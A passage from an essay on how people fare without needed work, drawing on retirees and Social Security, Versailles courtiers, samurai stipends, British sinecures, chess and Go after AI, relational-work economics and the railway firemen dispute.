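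Retirees do little paid work, yet politicians are afraid to offend them. In the 2020 American election, 76% of citizens aged 65 to 74 voted, compared with 51% of those aged 18 to 24, according to the Census Bureau. The political scientist Andrea Campbell argues in *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) that Social Security, the American public pension system, gave retirees much of this influence. In the early 1950s, when benefits were small and many older people were poor, they were less politically active than younger adults. As the program grew, they became the most active age group.

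Campbell describes how the pension drew older people into politics. It gave them enough money to stop working, which left them time to follow the news and go to meetings. It also gave them a stake in what Congress did, since a single vote there could change the income of almost every older household. And because it made retirees a recognizable group with a common interest, organizations such as AARP could recruit them and candidates could seek their votes.

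The best evidence that retirees' stake in Social Security affects their political activity comes from poorer retirees. People with low incomes usually contact politicians less than richer people do, but Campbell found that poorer retirees were more active than richer ones on Social Security, on which they depended most. In 1981, the Reagan administration proposed a steep cut in pensions for people who retired at 62. Older people protested, and the Senate voted 96 to 0 against penalizing early retirees this way.

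The villagers of Marienthal had plenty of free time too, but they let their party memberships lapse and stopped reading the newspaper. The comparison suggests that losing a job doesn't by itself make people politically passive, and that a secure income can make them more active. The design of the income probably matters as well. Campbell contrasts retirees with Americans on welfare, who receive small, stigmatized benefits and take little part in politics. An AI dividend that went to everyone as a right would resemble a pension more than welfare.

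The case for optimism has a serious weakness, because retirees exert their influence through elections in states that workers still fund. Taxes on wages provide most of the money for Social Security. A group's leverage is the loss it can impose by withdrawing what it contributes, and retirees have little. If they stopped helping, families would need other babysitters and charities would lose volunteers, but government revenue would barely change. Their votes count as long as leaders respect elections, and it is uncertain whether leaders would keep doing so if they needed nobody's labor.

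Retirees also have allies that people in an automated economy might lack. Many of today's workers defend pensions because they expect to retire themselves and have retired parents. Retirees can also claim to have earned their benefits through decades of contributions. Franklin Roosevelt wanted workers to pay in to establish that claim, so that "no damn politician can ever scrap my social security program". People who had never held a job could not say they had earned an AI dividend and would have to claim it as citizens.

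Even in a democracy, votes may not be enough to protect retirees' incomes when the money comes from elsewhere. After 2010, Greek governments repeatedly cut pensions because the foreign lenders keeping the state solvent demanded it. Retirees could vote out the government, but the next one would still have to deal with the same lenders. The owners of the machines might have similar power over a government if they could move their income abroad.

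### Whether the excuse could cover everyone

The old and the sick are already exempt from the norm to work, and the norm can weaken when enough other people are out of work. In the first version of the European study, van de Kraats, Galama and Lindeboom (2022) cite the economist Andrew Clark's finding that unemployment no longer harmed the mental health of British men in areas where at least a fifth of people were unemployed. They also report that only 5% of European men aged 50 consider work unimportant in their lives, compared with 23% of those aged 70. But the other 77% of the 70-year-olds still consider work important, although nearly all of them have retired.

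Van de Kraats and colleagues describe three ways the norm of working can affect people without jobs. They may judge themselves by it, their family and friends may disapprove, and the state may make them prove that they are looking for work. Governments could drop the job-search rules quickly, but they have much less control over whether family and friends disapprove.

Governments could extend the excuse by lowering the pension age step by step as machines take over more jobs. People would then join a group that others already respect, instead of defending a new way of life. Governments have been doing the opposite. In Germany and the Netherlands, the share of people aged 55 to 64 with a job has risen by more than 35 percentage points in recent decades, while reforms have made early retirement less attractive. If the European study is right, higher pension ages also prolong the distress of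 older people who can't find work.

The norm would also lose much of its justification if machines did every job better. Elster, quoted in the same study, describes it as a norm "against living off other people". In a fully automated economy, nobody would have to work to pay the taxes that support a healthy 40-year-old on benefits. The hardest period might come earlier, while some people still had necessary jobs, as with Elster's objection to make-work.

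People who grow up after AI outperforms all human labor may not feel excused from work as retirees do. The long-term unemployed in Germany didn't need an unbroken career to benefit from retirement, but those who retired early because of unemployment needed at least fifteen years of pension insurance. Ponomarenko and colleagues left out anyone who had never had a job. The studies therefore show that people can stop working without shame after working for part of their lives, but almost no one in them had reached old age without ever having worked.

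## Court nobles and samurai: honoured posts without a function

Unlike retirees, who stop working after years in a job, French court nobles and Japanese samurai could go their whole lives without earning a living in the market, and they expected their sons to do the same. Many held honored posts with hardly any duties, or with duties a servant could have performed.

### Handing the king his shirt

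Louis XIV of France, who made Versailles his main residence in 1682, turned getting out of bed into a ceremony. By 1687, according to *Royal Bodies, Royal Bedrooms*, more than forty people could enter the bedchamber while the king was still in bed. One servant gave him his understockings and another his underdrawers. The grand chamberlain, who was always a duke, had the right to hand him his shirt, an honor that otherwise belonged to royal princes.

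According to Heraldica's *La Maison du Roi (the King's Household)*, the rest of the staff included a man in charge of neckties, eight clockmakers and, by the eighteenth century, three officers who served only at the banquet after a coronation. The valets and ushers did real work, but for many posts the household appointed four people, who each served three months of the year.

The best pay figures come from a legal treatise of 1784, long after Louis XIV's death. Each of the four gentlemen of the bedchamber then received 14,000 livres a year in wages, pension and fees, while a laborer might earn about 300. Household officers were also exempt from several taxes. But many French officeholders had bought their posts, and their "wages" were in effect interest on what they had paid.

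The highest posts were valuable family property. In 1717 the crown set the price of the post of grand equerry, the head of the royal stables, at one million livres. A king who wanted to give the post to somebody else would have had to ensure that the family received that sum, so it became hereditary in practice. Spangler argues in *Holders of the Keys* that both the grand equerry and the grand chamberlain came to hold hereditary sinecures. The gentlemen of the bedchamber had taken over most of the chamberlain's duties.

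These posts still gave their holders useful time with the king. The Count of Armagnac, grand equerry for much of the reign, used it to obtain offices and pensions for his followers. Losing that access could hurt a whole family. In 1684 the Prince of Turenne, standing in for his father as grand chamberlain, forgot to take off his gloves before handing the king his shirt, and the gloves' fringes hit the king in the face. Louis, already tired of the prince's manners, sent him away from court, and an uncle who was a cardinal had to try to make peace.

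Nobles fought over rank even when little work depended on it. After Louis XIV died in 1715, the grand equerry quarreled with his former subordinate over the smaller of the two royal stables. The Council of State did not resolve the dispute, because it confirmed the rights of both men.

### Did Versailles tame the nobles?

The sociologist Norbert Elias argued in *The Court Society* (1969) that Louis used this competition to control the nobility. Great nobles had taken up arms against the government in the Fronde, a series of revolts between 1648 and 1653. At Versailles they competed for the king's attention instead. Elias wrote that each act in the rising ceremony had "an exactly graded prestige-value", so Louis could raise one noble and lower another by changing who held a candle or a shirt. Nobles busy watching each other were unlikely to unite against him.

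The University of Oregon's *From Week 3* summarizes the argument that nobles had to attend court, where life was ruinously expensive, and depended on the king's favor to pay for it. Some went to great lengths to be noticed. *The King's Associates* tells of a duke who stood at the foot of a staircase at seven every morning, winter and summer, to greet the king's companion, Madame de Maintenon, as she left. Elias thought Louis's power was limited, because the king had to keep the rivals in balance, and that tied him to the ceremony too.

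Other historians doubt that honors could have achieved so much. Beik (1985), in *Absolutism and class*, points out that the obedient courtiers and the earlier rebels "were the same individuals", and that the theory leaves out the nobles who stayed in the provinces. Beik himself traced where tax money went in Languedoc, in southern France. *Tax flows and society* (1985), a chapter of the same book, describes taxation as a flow of wealth that people with influence or privilege could tap before it reached the king.

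In 1677, for example, the tax district of the diocese of Toulouse raised 317,995 livres. According to the book's *Appendix* (1985), local authorities had added 24,479 livres of this, most of which went straight to local notables. The authorities spent 5,480 livres on banquets, refreshments and stipends for those attending one annual meeting. Swann (1999) explains in *War and Finance in Burgundy in the Reign of Louis XIV, 1661-1715* that much of the rest of Languedoc's taxes also stayed in the province and paid for troops, a canal and the salaries of officeholders. Peasants paid for this arrangement between the king and the local elite.

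The great nobles at court also had real responsibilities. According to *Provincial Power and Absolute Monarchy* (Swann, 2003), they served as generals, provincial governors, ambassadors and bishops, and governors who lived at Versailles could speak up for people in their provinces. *Au cœur du palais* (Horowski, 2019) studies 4,798 officeholders and concludes that Versailles was "not a gilded prison". Fewer than a hundred families dominated the court for over a century, and they eventually displaced the ministers they had once supported.

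This reply is convincing about the nobles' income, but less so about their independence. Governors seem to have lost influence in Provence and in Languedoc itself. In Burgundy, where an assembly of clergy, nobles and towns had to approve taxes, the king asked for 1.2 million livres in 1668 and the assembly offered 600,000. After more than two weeks of bargaining, it agreed to the full amount, because otherwise it would have had to pay for supplying troops who passed through. *The Absolutism of Louis XIV as Social Collaboration* (Beik, 2005) quotes the historian John Hurt, who thinks the argument that royal power was limited has gone too far.

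The two accounts are compatible. Nobles gave up armed revolt but kept their estates, commands and share of the taxes. Because they had these other sources of power, their ceremonial posts are weak evidence about whether make-work can preserve a group's power.

### Warriors without wars

The samurai had been the soldiers in Japan's civil wars, which the Tokugawa shoguns, a family of military rulers, ended in the early seventeenth century. After the army put down a rebellion in 1638, Japan had no major war for more than two hundred years. The samurai nonetheless remained an official warrior class with the right to wear two swords. In the early 1870s they and their families numbered about 1.9 million, or nearly 6% of the population.

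Most samurai no longer controlled land. They lived in castle towns on hereditary stipends measured in *koku* of rice. One koku, about 180 liters, was roughly enough to feed a person for a year. A senior retainer might receive thousands of koku, while a foot soldier might have to feed and clothe a family on fewer than twenty.

Lords turned many of their warriors into officials, who collected taxes, judged disputes, kept accounts and taught in schools. Others guarded gates that faced no threat of attack. There were more samurai than posts, so men often took turns at the same job. The shogun's government put those of its own retainers who had no post into a reserve group, whose members paid a levy instead of serving.

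Katsu Kokichi, a minor retainer, had a respected title and a secure stipend of 41 koku, but they gave him little to do. He spent years calling on officials in the hope of a post and never got one. His autobiography, *Musui's Story*, describes a life of brawls, debts and sword dealing, and he offered it to his descendants as a warning.

Rank mattered a great deal, though people could hardly change theirs. The writer Fukuzawa Yukichi, the son of a low-ranking samurai, recalled in 1877 that the roughly 1,500 samurai of his home domain had been divided into more than a hundred grades. Lower samurai had to prostrate themselves before upper samurai and could not marry into their families. Many lower samurai did craft work at home because their stipends were too small to live on.

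The stipends were less safe than they looked. Lords who ran short of money "borrowed" part of their retainers' pay, sometimes as much as half, and often never repaid it. A samurai could not easily serve elsewhere, and in peacetime a lord lost little if his warriors were discontented.

Ming China suggests what could happen to such a class without official work. By the dynasty's end in the seventeenth century, the emperor's relatives numbered between 100,000 and 200,000, according to Duindam (2024), in *A Global Social History of Princes, Courts and Elites*. The state paid them stipends but barred them from regular careers, and the payments emptied the treasury. Officials discussed letting them take the civil service examinations, but the dynasty never allowed it. Samurai, by contrast, ran Japan's government and later abolished their own class.

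### How the samurai lost their stipends

In 1868, samurai from a few southwestern domains overthrew the shogun in the name of the emperor. Three years later the new government abolished the domains and took over their debts and stipends. The stipends consumed about a third of state revenue while the government wanted to build railways and a modern army.

The first change was conscription, which from 1873 required men of any class to serve in the army for three years once they turned twenty, although the law allowed many exemptions. The decree announcing it described samurai as men who carried two swords and lived in idleness at other people's expense. The government also began to tax stipends and offered to buy them out, but most samurai kept their stipends.

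In 1876 the Meiji government banned the wearing of swords in public and made the exchange of stipends for government bonds compulsory. More than 300,000 people received bonds worth about 174 million yen in total. The terms favored those with the smallest stipends. A man with 20 yen a year received fourteen years' worth, or 280 yen, in bonds at 7% interest, so his income fell only slightly, to 19.60 yen. A lord with 100,000 yen a year received only five years' worth at 5%, so his income fell to 25,000 yen.

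Small stipends had never been enough to live on, and the government had already cut them before 1876. The typical bondholder in the lowest group earned about 29 yen a year in interest, less than half what a Tokyo laborer made. Inflation soon reduced the value of that income, and many samurai sold their bonds or lost the money in businesses they didn't know how to run.

Some samurai fought back. In early 1877, Saigō Takamori, one of the leaders of the revolution of 1868, marched out of the Satsuma domain with an army that grew to about 30,000 men. Satsuma had an unusually large warrior class, about a quarter of its people. The rebels besieged the castle at Kumamoto, but its garrison, mostly conscripts, held out for some fifty days until help arrived. By September Saigō was dead and the government had destroyed his army. Samurai never again mounted a serious armed revolt.

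The stipends survived more than two centuries of peace because samurai were the country's only trained soldiers, and nobody could safely stop paying them. Conscription then gave the government soldiers of its own, so it no longer needed the samurai's ability to fight, which had given them leverage. Within four years, the government had ended the stipends and defeated the men who objected.

The government had other reasons for the reform, including the need for money and the fear of Western powers. Not all samurai lost influence. The ministers who abolished the stipends were samurai themselves, and former samurai later held far more than their share of posts in the civil service, the police and the schools, because the new state needed people who could read, write and run an office. If machines did every job better, a class that was no longer needed would have no such second career.

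### British sinecures and the direction of cause

Britain's sinecures show why it is risky to assume that an empty post makes its holder powerful. The writer Horace Walpole, son of Britain's first prime minister, held three posts in the Exchequer, the state's revenue office, by his early twenties. One was for supplying it with paper and pens. Deputies did the work, and Walpole lived largely on the income for the rest of his life. John Pratt, later Marquess Camden, became a teller of the Exchequer in 1780, aged 21. His father had been Lord Chancellor, the country's highest legal officer. By 1808 the post paid more than £20,000 a year.

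Both men's families got these posts because they already had power, and the income then helped them keep it. Ministers gained power too, since a member of Parliament with a sinecure had a reason to vote with the government. In 1780 the House of Commons resolved that the influence of the Crown "has increased, is increasing, and ought to be diminished".

An act of 1782 abolished more than a hundred offices. Parliament got rid of most of the others gradually, often by waiting for the holder to die, and in 1834 it closed the old Exchequer posts. Aristocrats and landowners still dominated British cabinets for decades, because they kept their land, their wealth and their seats in Parliament. A government that gave every citizen a sinecure would be providing a salary without these other sources of power. The salary might even make people more dependent on whoever could take it away.

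### Collier on life without a work ethic

Even if empty posts do not create power, they could give people respect and a place in society. Clara Collier doubts that this would turn out well. Collier's essay *After Work, We'll Have Each Other* (*Asterisk*, 2026) considers a future in which AI does all the economically necessary work and people are left with their relationships, perhaps including relational work. Collier does not believe that people need jobs for a meaningful life, but thinks they need the respect of their peers.

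A modern job lets people earn respect through what they do. Collier argues that where people take no pride in work, they get respect from belonging to a group, so they put great effort into defending the group's reputation and their own place in it. They gossip, rank one another and punish anyone who is different. At Versailles, for example, the Duke of Saint-Simon, the court's best-known memoirist, spent much of his life in disputes over matters such as whether magistrates could wear a certain hat in front of dukes.

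Collier's closest modern case comes from Susan Ostrander's *Women of the Upper Class* (1984), a study of wealthy women in an unnamed Midwestern city. Only one had a job, but all sat on the boards of institutions such as the opera, the symphony and hospitals, where they mostly raised money. About a third disliked this work but felt they had to do it. None cared much whether it achieved anything tangible for the community, and one told Ostrander, "It's that illusion of being useful that's satisfying."

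This volunteering resembles unpaid make-work, and most of the women enjoyed it, although several suspected that it accomplished little. That fits poorly with Elster's claim that people esteem workers for producing something others want. But the women's esteem came from one another, and the work helped set them apart from people of lower rank. They did not want paid managers or the people they served to have too much say. One woman from an equally grand family in another city still called herself an outsider after twenty years. A guaranteed job open to anyone would not provide that distinction.

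Collier also uses *The Urban Villagers* (1962) by the sociologist Herbert Gans, who lived among working-class Italian Americans in Boston's West End. The men had insecure jobs and thought little about them. They cared about their standing among the relatives and childhood friends they saw every evening. Boys who did too well at school risked merciless bullying. When the city decided to demolish the neighborhood, the residents repeatedly failed to organize against it, partly because they distrusted anyone who tried to lead them. Their close ties gave them company and support, but almost no political influence.

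Besides a lack of pride in work, the three groups had in common that people were mostly born into them, and members of a hereditary group have reason to guard its borders whether they work or not. The nobles and the wealthy women also had privileges to protect. The West Enders were poor, and Gans thought they had good reason to distrust institutions that outsiders controlled. They also had jobs, so their case can show what happens when people take no pride in work, but not when they have no work.

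A fair test would compare working groups with groups that have neither work nor inherited rank. Collier offers one such comparison, citing Gans's finding that the West Enders were far more conformist than middle-class suburbanites. But Collier admits that people who wanted an office job and a house in the suburbs had already left the West End, which would make those who remained look more alike.

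Gossip at Versailles was also partly a way to earn a living. Pensions and offices depended on the king's favor, so a courtier who misjudged an alliance could lose income as well as standing. With a secure AI dividend, people would have less reason to seek favor with the powerful, unless the best remaining jobs went to those with connections. Collier accepts that a world without work does not inevitably produce court life, and that modern societies would start from "a much saner" place.

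The samurai, whom Collier does not discuss, fit part of the argument. They prized duty and many worked in offices, but they were still obsessed with rank, so a sense of duty evidently did not prevent that obsession. Retirees are a more hopeful case, because almost anybody can become one. Unlike the West Enders, who could not save their homes, American retirees organized well enough to save their pensions. But most retirees had spent decades in ordinary jobs, where they could learn to cooperate with people outside their family and friends.

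## Chess, Go and work valued because a person does it

Unlike court nobles and samurai, who often had little to do in their posts, professional chess and Go players train for years to do something a machine does better, and people still pay to watch them. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Nearly two decades later, in March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one at Go, an East Asian game in which two players place stones to surround territory.

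### Players, audiences and prize money

Chess is far more popular than it was in 1997. Chess.com, the largest chess website, passed 100 million registered accounts in 2022 and 200 million in 2025, although many are inactive. The growth owes more to the internet, the pandemic and the Netflix series *The Queen's Gambit* than to Deep Blue, but superior machines evidently did not put people off. Machines also help audiences follow games, because broadcasts show a computer's estimate of who is winning and even a beginner can see when a grandmaster blunders. Go has done less well. Leisure surveys in Japan counted more than ten million players in the early 1980s and fewer than two million by the early 2020s, but most of that decline came before AlphaGo.

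Prize money at the top has not grown with the audience. The prize fund for the world chess championship was $3 million in 1990 and $2.5 million in 2024, about a third as much after inflation. In Go, the world number one, Shin Jin-seo, set a Korean record in 2022 with prize winnings of over 1.4 billion won (about $1.1 million), only slightly more than Lee won in 2014. Sponsors' interest varies from year to year, so these figures don't show that machines reduced anyone's income. Most chess grandmasters have never been able to live on prizes, so they also teach, write or stream.

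The players are not competitive with the machines. *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* (이, 2026) reported that Shin lost the first game of a three-game match against the Go engine KataGo in July 2026. People beat such engines so rarely that PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* reported one series win as a first.

### Why Lee Sedol quit and how others improved

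Lee retired in November 2019, aged 36. CNN (2019) quoted him as saying that even if he became the number one, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". According to The Star's *Defeated by AI, a legend in the board game Go warns* (2024), he had thought of Go as an art that expressed a player's personality, and after AlphaGo he "could no longer enjoy the game". His older brother, also a professional, was shocked by the match too, but kept playing and now trains with AI.

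Lee left professional Go when he could have kept playing, since AlphaGo had not taken any of his tournaments from him. Like the pharmacist in Gans's model, he lost something just by knowing that the machine existed. In August 2026 he described himself to the Korean newspaper Financial News as someone who had lost his job to AI.

Most professionals kept playing and got better. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used the Go program KataGo to grade 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play had changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. Players also began to depart from known sequences earlier in the game. On the researchers' quality index, new moves were on average 0.61 points worse than familiar ones before AlphaGo and 0.09 points worse afterwards.

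Professional Go players did more than memorize the machine's moves. About 60% of their moves differed from KataGo's preferred move, and those moves improved too. Moves after the twentieth also improved, and by that point 99% of games have reached a sequence nobody has played before. Access to the software seems to have mattered more than the shock of defeat, since *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) found little improvement until free AI programs and analysis tools became available.

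*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly unsettled fights in different parts of the board depend on one another. Professionals have kept more such fights open at once since 2016 than before, although the trend began around 2008, when Go programs were much weaker. People still make more mistakes as the number of open fights grows, while the strongest engines do not.

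AI may also have made play more uniform. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) found that online chess players with more experience of AI analysis used a less diverse set of openings as a group. In a survey of chess experts for *Mixture of Masters* (2026), 60% thought reliance on AI had flattened differences in style. Lee believes AI has widened the gap between strong and weak Go professionals because the best players use it better, according to 서울신문's *‘알파고 대국’ 10주년 맞은 이세돌 “상위 기사들이 AI 활용 잘 해* (2026).

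### Games as a replacement for work

Chess is still worth playing when machines play it better, because nobody needed the moves for anything outside the game. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer wants the ball in the hole but accepts a rule against carrying it there. A car can cover a marathon course faster than any runner, but a runner who took one would not have run the marathon. Similarly, a chess player who secretly copies an engine's moves has not played the game themselves, which is why tournaments search players for phones.

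By this definition, some make-work could be a game. A gardener who tends roses by hand because she enjoys it has accepted an unnecessary obstacle, as the golfer does. A wage would not change this, since professional golfers are paid too. But a man who sweeps a street only to keep his benefits has not chosen the obstacle for its own sake. If organizers want make-work to resemble a game, they should probably admit that a machine could do the work and let people choose their tasks. Howard considered the opposite approach for today's economy, which was to hide the subsidy.

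Suits saw that people might not be satisfied with this. In his imagined utopia, where machines supply everything, a man who loves carpentry can build houses only as a game. The Grasshopper, the book's main character, fears that such people would decide their lives were worthless once they realized nobody needed the houses.

John Danaher is more optimistic in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He argues that paid work is bad for most people and getting worse, so they should welcome its end. People could then merge with technology to keep up with it, but Danaher prefers what he calls a virtual utopia, where they spend their time on games and other pursuits with no serious consequences. These pursuits needn't involve computers. In a climbing club, for example, people can develop skill, courage and friendship, and set the difficulty to suit themselves.

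One objection is that an achievement nobody needs is worth less. The philosopher Thomas Hurka, who argues that games are valuable because they are difficult, accepts that an equally difficult achievement with a worthwhile result is better. A researcher who cures a disease after ten years of work has achieved more than someone who spent those years becoming a chess champion. The objection is convincing, but it doesn't favor make-work over games. If a machine could find the cure in an afternoon, nobody would need a person to do the same research by hand either, and withholding the cure to give the researcher a purpose would be cruel.

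In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom says he thinks advanced technology could make leisure activities unnecessary as well as work. If a pill kept people fit and a robot were a better parent, they would have less reason to exercise or to raise their own children. Bostrom calls this deep redundancy, while losing one's job to a machine is shallow redundancy. People could still adopt artificial purposes, such as winning a game, and they would have some purposes they didn't need to invent. If a woman wants her brother to write the speech for her wedding himself, a better speech from a machine does not give her what she wants. Her wish gives him a reason to write it, and unlike Gans's pharmacist, he is not replaceable.

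### Imas's case for a relational economy

If enough people want things that only a person can give them, that demand could also create paid jobs. The economist Alex Imas argues in *What will be scarce?* (2026) that automation would increase demand for this relational work. He notes that Starbucks spent years automating its cafés, then reversed course and hired more baristas after concluding that customers valued the hospitality.

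Imas starts with the history of farming. About 40% of American workers had farm jobs in 1900, and fewer than 2% do today. Machines made food cheap, but people can eat only so much, so they spent the savings on other things. Workers moved to factories and then to services. He cites Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who attribute over 75% of such shifts to people wanting different things as they get richer, and the rest to changes in relative prices.

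Suppose a household with $60,000 a year spends $50,000 on goods that machines can make and $10,000 on music lessons, restaurant meals and child care. If automation cuts the price of the goods by 80%, the same goods cost $10,000, which leaves $40,000 to spend. Imas expects much of that money to go to services that people value partly because a person provides them. American households in the top fifth by income spend 4.3 times as much overall as those in the bottom fifth, and the ratio is much larger for in-person dining, entertainment and education.

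Imas also gives a reason why people would not soon have enough of such services. Following the writer René Girard, he argues that people want things partly because others want them and can't have them. In experiments he ran with Kristof Madarasz, people would pay roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that others, chosen at random, could not get it. In another experiment, with Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints. They valued a human-made print 44% more when it was the only copy, but an AI-made print only 21% more, apparently because they felt that a machine could always make another.

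Imas argues that workers' share of national income would not fall to zero, and that relational work could remain a substantial part of rich economies. He does not claim that workers' share would hold steady or rise. He is more worried about poorer countries that depend on making goods for rich ones.

### What buyers pay for human-made goods

People say they prefer human work. In the survey for *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% said they would pay more for it. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews many experiments in which people rated the same painting, song or headline lower after hearing that a machine had made it.

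Such ratings are a poor guide to what people will pay. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, had 654 Americans read the first part of a short story by GPT-4. They told half the readers that an AI had written it and let the other half believe it was by a published author. Readers who knew about the AI rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower, but they offered nearly the same share of a 50-cent bonus to read the ending. This was true even among the about 36% of readers who said they valued human writing more.

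In an experiment by Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement (2026), listeners liked AI-generated songs better than human ones, but were willing to pay less for them once they knew that an AI had made them. This drop came mainly from pop listeners rather than fans of electronic dance music, perhaps because pop fans care more about the singer.

The most thorough test is a market for computer games. *Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) had amateurs and creative professionals improve simple games by giving an AI coding agent three rounds of instructions. For comparison, an AI wrote one set of instructions by itself. Buyers stated the most they would pay, up to a dollar, to play an improved game instead of the original. They had a reason to be honest because a random draw set the price, as it had set the wage for the extra week in the Rohingya camp.

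In the first study, buyers offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for people's. The professionals had expected to beat the AI by 17 cents, but their games also drew lower offers than the AI's. Telling buyers who had designed each game made no clear difference. Across the studies, the AI's advantage was 6.8 cents when buyers didn't know and 6.0 cents when they did.

The experiment is also a small test of Gans's model. After watching the AI design a game alone, people were slightly less proud of their own next game (by 0.14 standard deviations, p = 0.05), but they enjoyed the work about as much as before and would still pay to do it.

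These results are bad news for people who hope to sell ordinary products under a "human-made" label, but they are less informative about relational work. All the human designers in the games market used AI, the buyers never met them, and each game lasted about a minute. None of these experiments tested the value of a relationship with a particular person, such as a patient's with a familiar nurse or a chess fan's with a player they have followed for years.

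### Could relational work employ everyone?

In chess, a few players earn most of the prize money. One broadcast can reach the whole world, so viewers can all watch the same few stars. The two finalists in the 2024 world championship shared its entire $2.5 million prize fund. Entertainment is also a small industry. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay by the economist Philip Trammell, reports that arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1% of American output, and that wages in the sector make up less than 0.6%.

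Care and teaching spread income more widely, because even the best nurse can look after only a few patients at a time. Imas counts nearly 50 million Americans in education, care, hospitality and similar services. But many of these jobs exist because machines can't yet do the work, and it is unclear how many customers would keep paying for a person if a robot did it better. Collier expects relational jobs to go to people with the right connections. In *When The Future Doesn’t Need Us*, Borretti doubts that such workers could gain much by going on strike.

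People could employ one another on a large scale only if money kept coming in from outside. A hairdresser and a music teacher can pay each other for haircuts and lessons, but both also have to buy food from whoever owns the machines. Suppose people spend a share m of their income on machine-made goods and the rest on one another's services, and each receives an AI dividend of D dollars a year. Average income Y is then the dividend plus what people earn from one another:

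Y = D + (1 − m) × Y, so Y = D / m

If people each received a $10,000 dividend and spent a tenth of their income on machine-made goods, average income would be $100,000, of which $90,000 would come from relational work. If they spent half their income on machine-made goods, they would earn only $10,000 each from relational work. Without a dividend, or purchases by the machines' owners, spending on machine-made goods would use up the money people pay one another, and the relational jobs would disappear. Relational work could therefore let a modest dividend support many jobs, but it wouldn't remove the need to share the income from machines.

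How many depends on whether the taste for human services lasts. Trammell first shows how even a weak preference could keep labor valuable. Suppose a person's satisfaction is:

u = 10 × (1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

K is the amount of machine-made goods and L the amount of human services. Machine-made goods can provide at most ten units of satisfaction and human services at most one, however plentiful they become. But machines can multiply faster than people. If L stays at 1, people spend about 9% of their income on human services when K is 1, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10. By then they have so many goods that another one is almost worthless, while an hour of somebody's time is as valuable as before.

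Trammell nevertheless expects labor's share of income to fall toward zero, because machines would also invent new things to want. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would spend nearly everything on singers. That didn't happen, because other people invented cars and smartphones. Human services also take up the customer's time. Someone might turn down even a free concert ticket to spend the evening on entertainment invented by machines.

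In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell applies this to the spending of the rich. At any given time the rich buy more human services than the poor, but people today are vastly richer than people were in the Middle Ages and still spend almost nothing on performers. Imas replies in the essay that he is asking which sectors will provide jobs as goods get cheaper, not what happens in the very long run. Trammell's argument seems stronger for entertainment, where new products compete for the same free time, than for care, where people may want a particular person's attention.

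Chess provides the longest record of whether people still prefer to watch humans once machines play better. Audiences could have switched to computer play at any time since 1997, and computer championships exist, but Trammell grants that people still spend more to watch humans. However, someone who always prefers watching Magnus Carlsen to watching an engine may still spend most evenings on films that no human made.

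## Railway firemen and the General Motors Jobs Bank: unneeded jobs protected by unions

Featherbedding makes employers pay for workers they do not want, unlike chess fans, who choose to pay to watch human players. An extreme form at American newspapers was work that printers called "bogus". When an advertiser supplied a ready-made printing mold, union printers set the same advertisement in type anyway, proofread it and melted the type down unused.

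In 1947 Congress banned unions from making employers pay for services that nobody performs. The Supreme Court ruled in 1953 that the ban did not cover bogus type, because the printers had actually done the work. Their work was discarded afterwards, much like the Lego figures that the experimenter took apart in the study of Harvard students. Most featherbedding is less absurd, since the workers usually do something useful.

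### Locomotives without a fire

A steam locomotive needed a fireman to keep the boiler going while the engineer drove, but a diesel has no fire to tend. American railroads began using diesels in freight yards in 1925 and on passenger trains in 1934. In 1937, they signed the National Diesel Agreement with the firemen's union. They still had very few diesels, so they probably expected the agreement to cost them little. It required a fireman on every passenger train and on freight and yard locomotives weighing more than 90,000 pounds, according to Emergency Board No. 177's *Report to the President* (1970). Presidents appoint such boards when a rail dispute threatens essential transport.

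Diesels replaced nearly all steam locomotives over the next two decades, and the union defended the rule even in small cases. In late 1947 it sent a strike ballot to all its members on the Pennsylvania Railroad. Emergency Board No. 61 reported that the dispute concerned three yard diesels that ran without firemen and weighed 88,000 pounds, just under the limit. In 1956 the railroads asked to abolish the rule but dropped the request in return for a three-year moratorium on wage demands, so the firemen gave up possible raises to keep their jobs.

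### The dispute of 1959 to 1972

The railroads tried again in November 1959, demanding an unrestricted right to decide when a diesel needed a fireman. In response, the unions asked for firemen on more locomotives. Both sides then agreed to have the question studied by a presidential commission made up of five members each from the railroads, the unions and the public. In February 1962 it concluded that the need for firemen to run freight and yard diesels safely and efficiently was not great enough to justify a rule requiring them. The railroads accepted the report, but the unions rejected it.

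After mediation failed again, a national rail strike seemed likely. In August 1963 Congress sent the dispute to compulsory arbitration, which it had never before imposed in peacetime. Time magazine reported that the arbitrators considered almost all of the 33,000 firemen on freight and yard diesels "not necessary". Their award let each railroad list the crews that could do without a fireman, but the union could keep firemen on up to 10% of those crews (National Mediation Board, 1964).

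The arbitrators rejected the charge that firemen were "paid to do nothing". Firemen could relay signals and keep a lookout, but on freight trains a brakeman usually rode in the cab too, which made a fireman unnecessary. The award protected most of the men. The Harvard Crimson's *The Railroads* (1963) reported that only 3,500 of 40,000 firemen would lose their jobs outright. The others could stay until they died, retired, quit or were offered a comparable job.

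By the time the award expired in March 1966, the railroads had eliminated about 18,000 firemen's jobs, roughly 60% of those it covered. The union wanted most of the lost jobs restored. At hearings in 1970, the railroads said that their remaining firemen cost $179 million a year and that restoring the lost jobs would add $233 million. Together, these amounts would have equaled about two thirds of the industry's net operating income in 1969. The railroads also said the cuts had already saved more than $1 billion.

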